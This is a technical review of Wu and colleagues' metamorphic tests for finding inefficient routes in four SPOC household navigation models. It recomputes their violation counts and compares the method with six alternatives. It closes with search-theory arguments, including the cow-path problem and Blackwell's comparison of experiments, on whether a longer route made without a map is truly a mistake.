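In the second relation, the agent has to recover from a single action that it didn't choose. Let the source run be θ = ⟨a₀, a₁, …, a_τ⟩. The tester keeps the actions before step t, replaces a_t with some other action a_ext, and lets the agent choose everything after that:

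θ′ = ⟨a₀, …, a_(t−1), a_ext⟩, followed by the agent's new actions.

The relation requires C(θ′) ≥ C(θ). The definition allows any step except the first and the last, but the experiments always use the midpoint, t = τ/2. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the tester replaced a left turn with a right turn. The source run took a detour around a corner at the edge of a room, and the follow-up run avoided that detour and was more than 40 steps shorter.

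This is the easiest of the four changes to justify by replay. The house, the start, the target and the camera all stay the same, and the replaced action is in the recorded list and counts as a step. Replay only requires the robot to move the same way each time.

The replaced action makes the task only slightly harder. Raising the arm instead of moving ahead wastes one step. Moving back instead of ahead adds two steps, the backward move and a forward move to undo it. A wrong turn also adds two, because every movement of the base has an opposite of the same size. So if the agent recovers perfectly, the change can hide at most two wasted steps in the second half of the source run.

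The test can miss any amount of waste in the first half of the route, which both runs share. An agent that wandered for 50 steps and then took the best route from there would pass. The shared half also limits how much shorter the follow-up run can be. If the source run took 100 steps, the follow-up run contains 50 of them, the replaced action, and at least one action to stop, so it can be at most 48 steps shorter. The reduction is always less than half.

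This limit holds only if the tester keeps the first half of the run unchanged. Wu and colleagues write the planner as a rule that always chooses the most probable action, and such a planner would repeat the first half without intervention. But the SPOC models sample their actions, so the tester has to make the robot carry out the recorded actions while the model receives the images, and only then let the model choose. If the software instead started a fresh run and replaced one action halfway through, the agent might already be in another room. Replay could still prove that the source run was too long, but the replaced action would have contributed little to that finding.

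### Narrowing the camera view

The third relation makes the condition for completing the task stricter. Every outcome that satisfies the stricter condition Ωʳ also satisfies the original condition Ωᵒ (Ωʳ ⊂ Ωᵒ), so a run that meets Ωʳ should take at least as many steps as one that only has to meet Ωᵒ.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this by changing "find the pillow" with a 90-degree field of view to "pick up the pillow" with a 45-degree one. Picking up a pillow is stricter than finding it, because a robot must find the pillow before it can pick it up. The experiments, however, keep the instruction the same and only multiply the camera's field of view by a factor between 0.75 and 1. The 45-degree view in the illustration would need a factor of 0.5, which is outside this range. With a factor of 1, the follow-up run would just be a second attempt at the source task.

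A camera's field of view affects the model's input, and it also affects what counts as success, but only because the target must be in view when the agent stops. A narrower field of view makes this requirement stricter, because fewer final positions and headings put the target in view.

Replay works only if success in the narrow view implies success in the wide one. The Allen Institute for AI defines an object as visible in AI2-THOR if some part of it is in the frame, it is within a set distance of the agent, and a ray from the camera reaches it without hitting something else first. Narrowing the view affects only the first condition. If the camera keeps its position and direction, the narrow image shows just the central part of the wide one. A final position that counts as success in the follow-up run therefore also counts as success in the source scenario, if the tester uses the same distance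 limit for both.

The reverse isn't true, so the change can add steps to the best route. Ehsani and colleagues use cameras with a vertical field of view of 59 degrees, pointed 30 degrees downwards, so the top edge of the image is almost horizontal. If the tester multiplies the field of view by 0.75, the top edge drops to about 8 degrees below the horizontal. An object on a shelf 10 centimetres below the height of the camera is in the wide image from 2 metres away, but the robot has to come within about 72 centimetres to get it into the narrow one, which takes seven more moves.

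The argument depends on how the benchmark defines "in view". Batra and colleagues describe a variant called oracle-visibility, in which the agent succeeds if it could see the target from its stopping place by turning or tilting the camera. Under that rule, the narrower camera hardly affects what counts as success, so the best routes for the two tasks are nearly the same length and replay still works.

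The comparison could fail if success required the target to cover a minimum number of pixels. At a fixed image size, narrowing the view from 59 to 44 degrees makes an object near the centre about 1.4 times as tall and almost doubles its area. A target that covers 60 pixels in the wide image would cover nearly 120 in the narrow one. If the minimum were 100 pixels, the follow-up run would succeed at a place where the source run would fail. Batra and colleagues recommend starting with a minimum of one pixel, which makes the problem negligible for ordinary household objects, but they expect benchmarks to tighten the rule over time.

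According to the Allen Institute for AI, the simulator keeps the latest field of view when a tester resets the scene, unless the tester specifies a new one. A tester who narrows the field of view for one follow-up run and forgets to restore it will also run the next source task with the narrower view.

In the example from Wu and colleagues, an agent looking for a chair missed one at first and went on exploring. With 75 percent of the original field of view, it noticed a chair sooner and took a shorter route. Replay can prove that the first route was too long, but it can't show whether the narrower image was harder or easier for the model to interpret.

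### Changing materials and lighting

In the fourth relation, the tester changes details that should be irrelevant to the task, such as the colour of the light. The formula is again C(θ′) ≥ C(θ), where θ′ is the run in the altered house. In one example, an agent looking for a bed took 149 steps in the original lighting and 44 in dimmer light. This 70 percent saving is the largest among the examples for which Wu and colleagues give exact step counts. Neither this change nor the narrower camera fixes any part of the follow-up run in advance, so only the length of the shortest route limits the saving.

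The changes in the experiments correspond to two simulator commands. The Allen Institute for AI's *domain randomization* page describes a command that gives each object a new material of a similar type, so that a chair doesn't end up with the surface of a plant. The other command multiplies the brightness of each light by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and can give the light any hue. Wu and colleagues report the same ranges, which are the simulator's defaults. By default, each light also gets its own random values, so a room can look very different even though the furniture hasn't moved. For example, it could have a dim red lamp next to a bright blue one.

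Replay requires every wall, obstacle and target to stay in the same place. The two commands used in the experiments meet this requirement, because the simulator uses a separate command to move objects. The written definition is looser because it also allows changes to "decorative items". For example, removing a large floor vase from a narrow passage might open a shortcut, and replaying the follow-up run in the source house would then drive the robot into the vase.

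An instruction can also depend on an object's colour or material. Ehsani and colleagues describe the target in detail in a separate set of tasks, as in "the brown vase painted orange with a bird on the side". Changing the vase's material might make that description wrong. To avoid this, they didn't write descriptions for the simulator's original objects, whose materials they wanted to be able to randomise. The problem doesn't arise when the instruction names only a category, such as "bed", as in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

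The geometry is the same in both houses, so actions that work in one also work in the other, and the best route has the same length. Any difference in length between the two runs therefore proves that the longer one wasted steps. Wu and colleagues use the result only when the follow-up run is shorter, because they are testing the source run. A tester who wanted to find as many bad routes as possible could also use the cases where the source run is shorter, which show that the follow-up run was not optimal.

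### From two runs to a reported violation

All four relations use the same detection algorithm. Its inputs are a source case, a follow-up case, the planner and the relation under test.

1. The program runs the planner on the source task.
2. It runs the planner on the follow-up task.
3. If either run failed, it reports a failed execution and makes no comparison.
4. It counts the steps in each run, C_s for the source and C_f for the follow-up.
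5. If C_f < C_s, it reports a violation.

The program also returns the name of the relation and both step counts, so the tester can see how large the difference was. The test passes if the two counts are equal. There is no minimum difference for a violation, so a follow-up run of 99 steps against a source run of 100 counts as one, just like 113 steps against 367.

Two of the changes depend on the source run, because the tester doesn't know how long a quarter of that run is, or which action comes at its midpoint, until it has finished. Wu and colleagues present the follow-up case as an input that exists before the algorithm starts, which can't be literally true for these two changes. The new camera setting or lighting can be ready in advance.

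The third step discards a pair even if only the source run failed. Suppose an agent searches for 600 steps without finding the bed, then finds it in 100 steps after the tester changes the lighting. Eisenhut and colleagues would have counted the failed search as a fault. The algorithm here excludes the agent's worst searches from the comparison, so the remaining pairs are not a random sample of its runs.

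The algorithm doesn't include a replay. Adding one would add little time, since the simulator would only have to carry out a list of actions, without waiting for the model. At the 70 actions a second that Kolve and colleagues measured, replaying the 113-step run would take less than two seconds. The tester could then check each reported violation directly and catch a miscounted detour, an object that had moved, or a success rule that was looser in the follow-up run. Cheng and colleagues did something similar for driving when they replayed the original path in each changed scenario.

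### Choosing among the possible changes

A single source run allows a very large number of follow-up runs, with different temporary targets, replacement actions, camera settings and lighting. Wu and colleagues use a "diversity-guided filter" to choose among them. For each relation, the filter keeps the candidate that differs most from the source case, using a measure of difference suited to that relation.

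For the temporary target, it uses the distance from the path. Given candidate places b₁, …, bₙ, it chooses

b* = the bᵢ with the greatest perpendicular distance from the original path.

Elsewhere, they describe the choice as the target farthest from the original goal, which can be a different object. For example, a robot might go straight down a 10-metre corridor to its target. One candidate stands against the wall beside the starting point, 10 metres from the goal but almost on the path. Another is in a side room, 4 metres from the goal and about the same distance from the path. The formula selects the object in the side room, while the description selects the one beside the start, so the two versions would send the agent in quite different directions.

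To choose the replacement action, the tester asks GPT-4, a large language model, which candidate differs most in meaning from the planned action. If the plan was to move ahead and the candidates are moving back, turning right and raising the arm, GPT-4 might choose moving back. A bigger difference in meaning doesn't necessarily add more steps. Moving back and turning right each add two steps if the agent then returns to its plan.

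For the camera, the filter selects the field of view that differs by the most degrees from the original. For materials and lighting, it compares visual features such as colours and surfaces and keeps the scene least similar to the original.

Although its name refers to diversity, the filter compares each candidate only with the source case, not with the other follow-up cases, so it can keep making the same choice. For example, if the candidates for the camera always include a factor of 0.75, the filter will always choose 0.75. The filter does rule out follow-up runs with a factor at or near 1, which would barely change the task. Wu and colleagues report that filtering raised the share of violations by 4.3 percentage points on average.

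Choosing the largest change goes against the advice of Eniser and colleagues to keep changes small, but how much this matters depends on the change. New lighting doesn't change the best route, so even the most extreme lighting doesn't hide wasted steps. A narrower view can add steps at the end, when the agent has to bring the target into the frame. The conflict is greatest for the temporary target, because an object far from the original path is more likely to lead the agent away from the goal. The follow-up run then has to make up for every step of the detour before it can reveal any waste in the source run.

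## What did the tests find in four navigation models?

Wu and colleagues tested four SPOC models with the four relations and found violations in 31.9 percent of cases on average. A violation means that the model reached its target in fewer steps after a change that should not have made the task easier. The rate ranged from 15.7 to 50.3 percent depending on the model and the relation, and in about half of the violations the model saved more than a fifth of the steps.

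### The four models

All four models come from Ehsani and colleagues and have the same two-part design. The first part combines the camera images with the instruction, and the second takes the earlier images and actions into account. Wu and colleagues call them "planners", although the models choose one action at a time and never produce a complete plan.

The models learned to imitate the shortest-path program. At each point on a stored route, the training software calculated a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the program had taken there. The penalty was 0.22 if p was 0.8 and 2.30 if p was 0.1. Training adjusted the network to reduce the average penalty. The earlier actions in the model's input also came from the program rather than the model, so training included few examples, if any, of recovering from a wrong turn.

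Ehsani and colleagues generated about 190,000 houses with one to eight rooms, and set a sixth of them aside for validation and testing. They furnished the houses from a stock of 41,133 objects and recorded an average of 90,000 training episodes per task. In both training and testing, they randomly altered the colours of the camera images, and blurred and cropped the images.

Ehsani and colleagues found that a model searched better when trained on shortest paths than when trained to imitate a program that explored the house until the target came into view, even though the model has to search too. The model that imitated the exploring program found the object in 46.5 percent of episodes, compared with 57.0 percent for the model trained on shortest paths. Its score for efficient success was 27.9, compared with 46.2.

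The four models differ in the following ways:

- **DINOv2** is named after its image encoder, the part of the network that turns a picture into numbers. The encoder learned from images alone. This model found the object in 47.5 percent of episodes.
- **SigLIP** has an encoder that learned to match images with text, and it is also a larger network than the DINOv2 encoder. This is the ordinary SPOC model, with a success rate of 55.0 percent. Like DINOv2, it trained on four tasks: finding an object, picking one up, fetching one and visiting every room.
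- **SigLIP-Nav** has the same encoder but trained on seven kinds of navigation instruction, such as finding "a vase near a tennis racket and a basketball". Its success rate on plain object search was 57.5 percent.
- **SigLIP-Det** trained on the same four tasks as SigLIP and also receives the position and size of a box around the target in each camera image. The simulator supplies the box, so it is always correct. When the target is out of view, the model gets dummy values and has to search like the others. Its success rate was 85.0 percent.

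The four models share a design and much of their training data, so they are more like versions of one agent than independent agents. A fault found in all four might come from training them to imitate shortest paths, and agents trained another way might not have it.

### The test cases

The source tasks come from the object-search part of the SPOC benchmark, which uses 15 categories of target. Wu and colleagues ran 200 pairs of source and follow-up cases for each relation on each model, for a total of 3,200 pairs across four relations and four models.

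They also divided the cases into short, medium and long by the number of steps in the benchmark's reference path. An agent that wanders for 300 steps before finding a chair in the next room has therefore still completed a short case.

### How often the follow-up run was shorter

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the follow-up run took fewer steps than the source run.

| Model | Temporary target | Replaced action | Narrower view | Materials and lighting | Average |
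|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 |
| SigLIP | 27.0 | 20.0 | 37.1 | 40.6 | 31.2 |
| SigLIP-Nav | 33.3 | 21.0 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| SigLIP-Det | 50.3 | 24.5 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| Average | 33.6 | 20.3 | 36.9 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

Replacing an action exposed the fewest violations in every model, as one would expect, because the two runs share their first half and can differ only in the second. Narrowing the view and changing the materials or lighting exposed the most violations on average. In those tests, the follow-up run does not have to repeat any of the source run's route, so the two can diverge from the first step.

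The results for the temporary target are harder to explain. It adds a detour a quarter as long as the source run, which should hide a lot of waste, yet it exposed violations in half of SigLIP-Det's cases and in 67.2 percent of its short cases, the highest rate in the experiment. Wu and colleagues suggest that exact detection makes this model more sensitive to its target's location. The rate could also be this high if the step count was mistakenly restarted when the original target returned. A replay would show whether this happened.

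SigLIP-Det, the model that succeeds most often, also had the highest average rate, and DINOv2 had the lowest. Wu and colleagues attribute DINOv2's low rate to better generalisation, meaning it behaves more consistently when the scene changes. That may be right, but a model can behave consistently and still take inefficient routes.

### How many cases the percentages represent

Wu and colleagues define the violation rate as the number of violations divided by the number of executed test cases. With 200 pairs per model and relation, every rate should be a multiple of 0.5 percent. One rate is 50.3 percent, so the number of test cases behind it must not have been 200.

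The total numbers of cases and violations can be calculated from the detailed results. For SigLIP-Det's short cases with a temporary target, Wu and colleagues report rates of 45.9, 11.5 and 9.8 percent for the three sizes of saving. These match 28, 7 and 6 violations out of 61 cases. The same calculation gives 59 medium cases and 45 long ones, for a total of 83 violations in 165 cases, or 50.3 percent. The counts calculated this way reproduce the published rate for all 16 combinations of model and relation.

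The totals range from 93 to 111 cases for DINOv2, SigLIP and SigLIP-Nav, and from 163 to 168 for SigLIP-Det. The missing cases are almost certainly ones in which a run failed, since the detection algorithm then makes no comparison. Altogether, the experiment produced 616 violations in 1,888 cases.

Leaving out failures is reasonable, but it affects how the models compare. With a temporary target, the test exposed a violation in 23.7 percent of DINOv2's counted cases and 50.3 percent of SigLIP-Det's, about twice the rate. Out of all 200 pairs, it exposed 22 violations in DINOv2 and 83 in SigLIP-Det, nearly four times as many. To estimate how many inefficient routes a batch of tests will find, a tester needs the second comparison.

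Wu and colleagues are less clear about which failures they left out. The totals average 48 percent of the 200 pairs for DINOv2, 53 percent for SigLIP, 52 percent for SigLIP-Nav and 83 percent for SigLIP-Det, which are close to the success rates for a single run. If both runs had to succeed, the totals would normally be lower, unless a model nearly always failed in the same houses both times. The totals may include some pairs in which only one run succeeded, in which case the violation rate among pairs that could be compared would be higher than the published one.

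Each rate for a single model and relation is based on about 100 cases, or about 165 for SigLIP-Det, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The rates for long cases are much less certain. DINOv2 had only 16 to 23 long cases per relation, so a single violation changes the rate by around five points.

Detection rates ranged from 8.7 to 67.2 percent across the 48 combinations of model, relation and case length. Wu and colleagues give the lower end as 18.7 percent, but that is DINOv2's rate for short cases with a replaced action, and seven rates are below it. The lowest is DINOv2's rate for long cases with a temporary target, where the test found two violations in 23 cases.

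Route length made the most difference with the temporary target. Pooled across all four models, the violation rate was 21 percent in long cases, 35 percent in medium ones and 46 percent in short ones. This may be because short cases leave more room for improvement. If the target is 20 steps away and the agent takes 100, a follow-up run can include a 25-step detour and still take far fewer steps. If the target is 200 steps away and the agent takes 280, a 70-step detour uses up nearly all of the 80 steps the agent wasted. For changes to materials and lighting, which don't add steps to the best route, the rates for long, medium and short cases were 35, 40 and 35 percent, with no clear trend.

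### How many steps the follow-up run saved

A violation can mean a saving of one step or of several hundred. Wu and colleagues therefore measure its severity as

VS = (L_orig − L_mut) / L_orig,

where L_orig is the number of steps in the source run and L_mut the number in the follow-up run. They call a violation slight if VS is at most 10 percent, moderate if it is above 10 and at most 20 percent, and severe if it is above 20 percent. For a source run of 40 steps, a saving of 4 steps is slight, 8 is moderate and 9 is severe. If the change did not shorten the best route, at least that share of the source run was unnecessary.

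The next table gives the number of violations in each band, worked out from the published percentages and added up over the four models.

| Change | Slight | Moderate | Severe | All violations | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary target | 30 | 30 | 109 | 169 | 471 |
| Replaced action | 50 | 25 | 24 | 99 | 475 |
| Narrower view | 37 | 37 | 102 | 176 | 476 |
| Materials and lighting | 60 | 27 | 85 | 172 | 466 |
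| Total | 177 | 119 | 320 | 616 | 1,888 |

Severe violations make up 52 percent of all violations. They occurred in 320 of 1,888 cases, or about one in six. That rate is probably more useful than the headline rate of 31.9 percent, which includes runs that differed by a single step. Such small differences usually aren't worth a developer's attention, but a route that could have been a fifth shorter is.

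The counts don't match the steady trend that Wu and colleagues describe, in which severe violations are always the most common and slight ones the least. Slight violations outnumber moderate ones by about three to two. When an action is replaced, half of the violations are slight and only a quarter are severe, because the shared first half makes a large saving difficult. To save more than 20 percent of the whole run, the agent has to save more than 40 percent of the second half.

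The severe band is also much wider than the others. It covers savings from 20 to 100 percent, while each of the others covers ten points. The large number of severe violations is still informative, but it isn't evidence for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the relations are especially good at detecting severe faults, because long detours may simply be common in these models.

The rate of violations depends heavily on the threshold the tester sets, in other robot tests too. Valle and colleagues applied metamorphic relations to robot arms in 9,320 pairs of runs and measured the distance between the gripper's two paths. About 77 percent of the pairs violated a relation with a tolerance of 10 centimetres, 48 percent with 20 centimetres, and 25 percent with 30 centimetres. They calibrated these tolerances on preliminary results, with manual inspection and help from experts. Wu and colleagues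 report every saving, however small, and their severity bands let a reader apply a stricter threshold.

### Comparison with six other methods

Wu and colleagues compared their method with six alternatives on the same models. Two of the alternatives are also metamorphic. One adds obstacles to the house, which shouldn't shorten the best route. The other adapts relations that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues developed for graph-search programs, and changes points on the map, threats in the environment or the geometry of the scene.

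Two other alternatives each check a property that an optimal route should have. The sub-problem method restarts the agent partway along its source route. The no-revisiting method divides the floor into squares and reports any run that enters the same square more than twice. It needs only one run, but it can detect only waste from going back over the same ground, so it would miss an agent that takes one long loop through the wrong rooms.

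The remaining two alternatives deliberately damage the model and run it again on the same task. One adds random noise to the network's weights, and the other inverts the outputs of some of its artificial neurons. If the damaged model finds a shorter route, the original route was too long, as in Sievers and colleagues' comparisons with earlier versions.

The table gives each method's violation rate as a percentage. The second row comes from a separate test in which Wu and colleagues switched off their filter for choosing follow-up cases.

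| Method | DINOv2 | SigLIP | SigLIP-Nav | SigLIP-Det | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four relations, with filter | 26.5 | 31.2 | 33.0 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Four relations, without filter | 21.8 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 32.2 | 27.6 |
| Geometric and other transformations | 19.8 | 26.4 | 28.9 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Added obstacles | 14.1 | 17.5 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Sub-problems | 8.6 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
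| No revisiting | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Inverted neurons | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Noise in the weights | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 2.2 |

In their introduction, Wu and colleagues compare their results with a rate of 5.7 percent for other methods. That figure is the mean of the four alternatives that aren't metamorphic, (12.2 + 5.1 + 3.2 + 2.2) / 4, and omits the two strongest competitors. The stronger of those two reached 27.3 percent, and Wu and colleagues' method leads it by 4.6 percentage points, or 17 percent in relative terms.

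The low rates for damaged models may arise because a network with inverted neurons seldom reaches the target, and a failed run can't show that another run's route was longer than necessary. This would explain why the method found nothing in three of the four models. Sievers and colleagues had far more success with earlier versions of a policy, but they had selected versions that performed well. The low rates show that damaging a network is a poor way to find shorter routes to compare with its own, but a well-trained second model might do much better.

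The sub-problem method's violations reveal inefficiency in the restarted run, so the method's 12.2 percent violation rate doesn't directly measure how many source routes were inefficient.

### What the filter added

Without the filter, the four relations had an average violation rate of 27.6 percent, compared with 27.3 percent for the adapted transformations. The filter therefore accounted for 4.3 points of the 4.6-point lead, and the choice of relations for only 0.3. On SigLIP-Nav, the unfiltered relations and the adapted transformations had equal rates. On SigLIP-Det, the adapted transformations found more violations.

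The comparison used a filter for the four new relations but not for the earlier ones, which weakens the claim that the new relations are better suited to navigation agents. A filter could presumably also choose among possible obstacles or transformations for the earlier relations, and might raise their violation rates by a similar amount. The results do support the narrower conclusion that choosing follow-up cases carefully exposes more violations than choosing them at random.

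The evidence for that conclusion is fairly good. The filter raised the violation rate by 0.9 to 8.2 points in all 16 combinations of model and relation, which would be unlikely if it had no effect. On average, it added 4.7 points for the temporary target, 2.9 for the replaced action, 5.3 for the narrower view and 4.4 for materials and lighting.

The filter helped with the narrower view and the temporary target, which is a little surprising because the large changes it favours there should hide more of the waste in the source run. The filter doesn't affect the source runs, so it must have made the follow-up runs either more efficient or more variable in length. The violation rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

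Wu and colleagues also wanted the filter to find a wider variety of violations. To measure this, they grouped the violations twice, once by what the agent saw at the start and once by its sequence of actions. They compared action sequences using the Levenshtein distance, the number of single insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Two routes that differ by one turn have a distance of 1. They chose the number of groups that separated the cases most cleanly.

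The diversity score is the number of different combinations of starting-view group and action group among the violations. For example, if five violations fall into (1, A), (1, A), (1, B), (2, A) and (2, A), where the number is the starting-view group and the letter is the action group, the score is 3. With the filter, the average score rose from 18.1 to 21.4.

That increase of about 18 percent is only slightly larger than the roughly 16 percent increase in the violation rate. More violations give more chances to find a new combination, so the score would probably have risen even if the filter had just found more violations of the same kinds. SigLIP-Det, for example, had the highest score of any model for the temporary target, 35, but also by far the most violations. Comparing equal numbers of violations would show whether the filter also makes them more varied.

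The score also reflects where a violation happened and what the agent did, but not why the route was too long. If two agents miss the same kind of object in the same way but in different rooms, the misses could count as two different combinations.

### Newer agents and other tests

Wu and colleagues list several limits of their experiment. They tested only navigation, although embodied agents also grasp, carry and clean things. They used one simulator, whose simplified physics may make a route look better or worse than it would be in a real building. The four relations cover only some properties of a good plan, and they compared routes only by number of steps.

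As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the four tests on newer navigation agents. A survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), describes the method as extending metamorphic testing from correctness to efficiency, but doesn't report that anyone has repeated the tests. The violation rates therefore apply only to models first described in 2023, and it isn't known whether newer agents would have higher or lower rates.

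Three later studies tested newer systems in related ways. The closest in method is *MetaSpace* (2026), in which Xu, Xiao and colleagues tested six agents built on large models that process both images and text. They took images from the agents' runs, asked the agents about directions, distances and sizes, and checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, an agent that places a lamp east of a sofa and the sofa east of a door should also place the lamp east of the door.

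The agents' average scores for spatial understanding were between 0.44 and 0.52, compared with 0.96 for people. The agents did worst on questions about direction, scoring below 0.38. Newer agents therefore seem likely to take inefficient routes, since an agent that confuses left and right will probably make unnecessary turns. But Xu and colleagues compared answers, not route lengths, so they didn't measure how often agents take inefficient routes.

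In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to testing three recent navigation agents in scanned buildings. They measured how far each agent's planned route departed from a near-optimal route computed by a program with access to the whole map. They used the comparison to trace failed runs to errors in perception, memory, planning or decisions. When they corrected these errors, between 81 and 97 percent of the failed runs succeeded.

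Chen and colleagues count a run as a failure if it ends too far from the target or exceeds the step limit, so their failure counts leave out the successful but inefficient runs that Wu and colleagues were looking for. Their comparison of planned routes could detect some of these runs, but only where a map is available.

The robot-arm tests by Valle and colleagues include a change in brightness, which resembles the lighting change in the navigation tests. They started only from runs in which the robot had completed its task, as Wu and colleagues in effect did by discarding failures. Their relation requires the gripper to follow nearly the same path in both runs, so a longer path, a shorter path and a different path of equal length can all violate it. Two experts described a sample of the failures, and those that the metamorphic tests had detected included inefficient movements, unstable control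 and collisions. Changing the brightness generally exposed fewer violations than placing an irrelevant object in the scene. In the navigation experiment, changing materials and lighting exposed more violations than adding obstacles did, 37.0 percent against 20.3 percent. The two experiments differ in too many ways for this contrast to be explained. For example, the navigation test changed the surfaces of objects as well as the light.

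## Is a longer route a mistake if the agent could not know the map?

A longer route is not necessarily a mistake. An agent in an unfamiliar house has to guess where to look first, and even the best possible guess will sometimes be wrong. A violation can prove that a shorter route existed, but not that the agent had any reason to prefer it at the time.

### Two standards for a good route

A route is optimal in hindsight if it is as short as the shortest path that someone who knew the whole map would take. A policy is optimal in expectation if it has the lowest average cost over all the layouts that are possible given what the agent has seen. To write the second standard as a formula, let m be a possible layout, p(m) its probability given what the agent has seen, and C(π, m) the cost of policy π in that layout. The policy is optimal in expectation if no other policy with the same observations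 has a lower value of

Σ p(m) C(π, m),

where the sum covers every possible layout.

Wu and colleagues use the hindsight standard, because their definition of a non-optimal decision compares a run only with other routes through the house the agent is actually in. (Seed-bugs are faults in hindsight too.)

The two standards can disagree even in a very simple house. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor and has to find a toilet. The toilet is 5 steps to the left with probability 0.7, or 5 steps to the right with probability 0.3, and the agent can't tell which until it reaches one end. If it goes left first, it takes 5 steps when the toilet is there. Otherwise it takes 15, because it has to walk 5 steps to the left, 5 back and 5 to the right. The average costs are

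left first: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8 steps,

right first: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 15 = 12 steps.

The best searcher therefore goes left first. Someone with a floor plan would take 5 steps every time, so not knowing the map adds an average of 3 steps to the best searcher's route, and better planning can't remove them.

Now suppose that the toilet is on the right and a tester applies the temporary-target test. The source run takes 15 steps. In the follow-up run, the agent walks 4 steps, about a quarter of that number, towards an object on the right, and then gets its original instruction back. It is 1 step from the right-hand end and 9 from the left-hand end, so checking the right first is now the better choice, although as far as the agent knows the toilet is still less likely to be there. The agent finds the toilet after 5 steps in total. The pair is a violation, and its saving of 67 percent is well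 inside the severe band.

When the toilet is on the left, the source run takes 5 steps and no follow-up run can be shorter. The test therefore flags a perfect searcher in 30 percent of layouts. (The probabilities here are invented, so the similarity to the average rate of 31.9 percent in the experiments is a coincidence.) If both sides were equally likely, the rate would be 50 percent. A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how often the test would flag a perfect searcher in the same houses.

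The problem grows with the number of places to search. Suppose four rooms each lie 10 steps from a central hall, and the target is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher takes 10, 30, 50 or 70 steps, depending on how many rooms it tries, so the average is 40. In three quarters of layouts, the best searcher's route is at least three times as long as the shortest path.

### How long can a good search take?

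Looking in a less likely place first can be better if it takes less effort. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026) proves a rule for cases where each look takes a fixed effort and has a fixed chance of finding the target, independently of the others. The searcher should divide each chance by the effort and start with the highest result. For example, suppose a look into the hall takes 5 steps and finds the mug with probability 0.2, and a trip to the kitchen takes 40 steps and finds it with probability 0.5. The hall comes first, because 0.2 / 5 is more than 0.5 / 40. The expected number of steps until the mug turns up or both looks have failed is then 5 + 0.8 × 40 = 37, compared with 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 42.5 for the opposite order.

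The first look fails four times out of five under this plan, so even the best searcher would waste those 5 steps in most houses. In a real house, the number of steps each look takes depends on where the robot is standing, so the rule is only a reasonable heuristic.

Some search problems involve no probabilities. In the line-search problem, a searcher on an endless straight line must find a target at an unknown distance in an unknown direction. *Online Competitive Searching for Rays in the Half-plane* (2025) describes this as a cow walking along a fence to find a hole. The usual measure of a search method is its competitive ratio, which *Online Searching with Turn Cost* defines as the highest possible ratio of the time the searcher takes to the time she would have needed if she had known where the target was.

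A good method is to alternate between the two sides and double the distance from the start each time: 1 step to the right, 2 to the left, 4 to the right, 8 to the left, and so on. The worst case is a target just beyond a turning point. If the target is slightly more than 16 steps to the right, the searcher turns round at 16, walks to a point 32 steps left of the start, and only then comes back and finds it. The six trips out and back take 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 126 steps, and the final walk to the target takes about 16 more. The total of about 142 is almost nine times the direct distance, and the ratio approaches 9 as the distances grow.

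Beck and Newman first showed that no method without random choices can guarantee a ratio below 9. Picking turning points partly at random can reduce the expected ratio to about 4.591, according to *A Nearly Tight Lower Bound for the d-Dimensional Cow-Path Problem* (2022).

More directions make the search harder. Ma and Yin (2026), in *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm*, give the best ratio without random choices for w endless paths from a common starting point as

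1 + 2w^w / (w − 1)^(w − 1).

This equals 9 for two paths, 14.5 for three and about 20 for four.

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis studied a more general problem in a 1989 paper called "shortest paths without a map". Their searcher moves through a network arranged in layers and learns the lengths of the next connections only when it reaches them. The difficulty depends on k, the largest number of points in any one layer, which is roughly the number of alternative routes the searcher has to track. Bubeck, Coester and Rabani (2022), in *Shortest Paths without a Map, but with an Entropic Regularizer*, report how the best achievable ratio of the searcher's route length to the shortest path length grows with k. Without random choices, it grows at least as fast as 2^k and at most as fast as k × 2^k. They present a randomised method whose ratio grows no faster than k². So even an excellent searcher can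 take a route many times longer than the shortest path if the building's layout is difficult enough.

The ratio of 367 to 113 steps in the toilet example is about 3.2, but even the perfect searcher in the corridor has a ratio of 3 whenever the toilet is on the right. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether the 367-step search was unreasonable. It is still high enough to make the run worth investigating, because an ordinary house is much easier to search than these worst cases. A house is finite, its rooms are connected in familiar ways, and toilets are seldom in living rooms.

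Worst-case ratios are also a poor way to compare agents. In the corridor, going left first and going right first both have a worst ratio of 3, although one takes 8 steps on average and the other 12. *Best-of-two-worlds analysis of online search* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Jin, 2018) makes the same criticism of the line-search problem, in which infinitely many strategies achieve the optimal ratio of 9.

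A tester can instead compare the agent with another searcher that also lacks the map. *Learning Semantic Priorities for Autonomous Target Search* (2026) divides the length of the agent's path by that of a program that explores the building without using any clues to the target's location. If the shortest path is 10 metres, the agent travels 30 metres and the exploring program travels 40 metres, the agent's route is three times as long as the shortest path but a quarter shorter than the program's.

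### More information can lead to a longer route

Some scenario changes take information away from the agent. If the agent makes the best use of what it sees, its follow-up runs are then longer on average, but individual runs can be shorter.

The general result comes from the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), in which "experiment" means any observation whose result depends on the unknown state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every decision, any set of expected losses achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. A decision maker who chooses optimally therefore never has a higher expected loss with the more informative experiment.

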